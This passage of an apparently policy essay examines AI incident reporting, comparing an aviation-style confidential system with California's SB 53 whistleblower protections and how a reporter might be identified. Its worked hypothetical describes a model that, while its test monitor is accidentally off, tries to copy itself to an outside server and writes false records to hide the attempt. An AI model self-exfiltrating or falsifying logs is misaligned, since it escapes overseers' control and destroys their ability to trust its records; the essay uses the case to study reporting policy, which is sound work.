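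| Reporter's name | Returned to the reporter, with no copy kept | Closed to records requests, with no duty to delete it |
| Reporter's own mistake | No fine or suspension if the conditions are met | No waiver |
| What the public sees | A searchable database of anonymous reports | No individual reports |

From 2027 the office must report anonymised totals to the legislature and the governor each year. Totals can show whether incidents are becoming more common, but an engineer at another company would learn little from being told that three models had deceived their developers.

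A more useful system for reporting AI incidents would separate collecting reports from enforcing rules, as aviation does with NASA and the FAA. NIST, the standards agency, could receive the reports because it does not punish companies, and staff from several developers could help design the form. Railways, hospitals and fire services have adapted the aviation model, so it can work in other fields. But the AI system would need technical analysts who could recognise a serious near miss, and independent ones are scarce.

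### An engineer who reports her own mistake

Suppose an engineer at a large developer in California maintains the software that monitors a new model during tests. On 2 March she enters a wrong setting, which switches the monitor off overnight. The model tries to copy itself to an outside server and writes false records to hide the attempt. A firewall blocks the copy. She discovers this on 3 March, and only she, her manager and three colleagues know that the monitor was off. The manager decides not to tell anyone outside the company because the copy failed.

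The incident probably falls under the rule on deception, although the company could argue that the risk of catastrophe did not materially increase. If the rule applies, the company must report the incident by 18 March.

If AI had a system like NASA's, the engineer could report her mistake by 13 March and receive a waiver, since she made it by accident. Current law does not guarantee her one. She could report anonymously to California's attorney general, but the attorney general would then have to ask the company about the monitor. The table shows how quickly her manager could work out who had reported. It also applies the simple model of the decision to report to an employee who has $1,500,000 to lose and values the benefit of reporting at $400,000. If the company were sure she had reported, there would be a 40% chance that it would punish her, and that chance falls in proportion to the company's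 certainty.

| What the manager knows | Chance that it was her | Expected cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| One of the other four must have reported | 25% | $200,000 |
| The questions mention a record that only she and one colleague had opened | 50% | $350,000 |
| She had also argued for reporting, which makes her four times as likely as that colleague | 80% | $530,000 |

She would still report with the first two clues, but with the third she would stay silent because the harm she risks outweighs the benefit. Neither hiding her name nor reporting through a lawyer removes any of these clues. Even if she leaves out every unusual phrase that an AI model might recognise, the facts still suggest that she is the source. The manager could also guess wrong and punish the colleague, who never agreed to take that risk.

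Incident reporters are easier to hide in aviation than in AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft into the same airports, so a report about a confusing runway sign could come from almost any of them. Eisenbraun notes that the aviation groups also had the names of airlines and the models of aircraft removed from the original database. Removing an AI developer's name would achieve less, because there are so few frontier developers, and removing the description of the failure as well would make the report useless.

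Her protection therefore has to work even if the company knows her name. SB 53 covers her because managing the risk from the model is part of her job, but the date of her report matters. Until 18 March, the company can still meet its deadline, so she would have to show that she reasonably believed its activities posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. From 19 March, she can also report that the company broke SB 53 by missing the deadline. This gives her clearer protection if she waits, whereas a ten-day rule would encourage her to report at once.

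Her own mistake weakens her case. If the company fires her, it will say the wrong setting was the reason, and an injunction under SB 53 cannot stop it from disciplining her for conduct unrelated to her retaliation claim. She could lose even though she was the only person who told the authorities, unless a colleague had made a similar mistake and kept his job.

A company could close this gap itself by promising not to punish accidental errors that staff report within ten days. The promise should exclude deliberate acts and repeated carelessness. The company should also give each reporter a dated receipt, to prove that she reported the error before anyone proposed to dismiss her. A developer might worry that the promise would make staff careless, but staff who know they will keep their jobs have less reason to hide a mistake that could happen again.

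The authorities can also make it less obvious that anyone reported. If they inspected every large developer's monitoring records each quarter, a question about the night of 2 March would not prove that they had a source. They could interview all five people separately and ask them the same questions. Requiring all five to report would also help, because obeying the rule would not mark the engineer as disloyal. The rule would put her colleagues at risk if they stayed silent, so it would need the same promise about honest mistakes.
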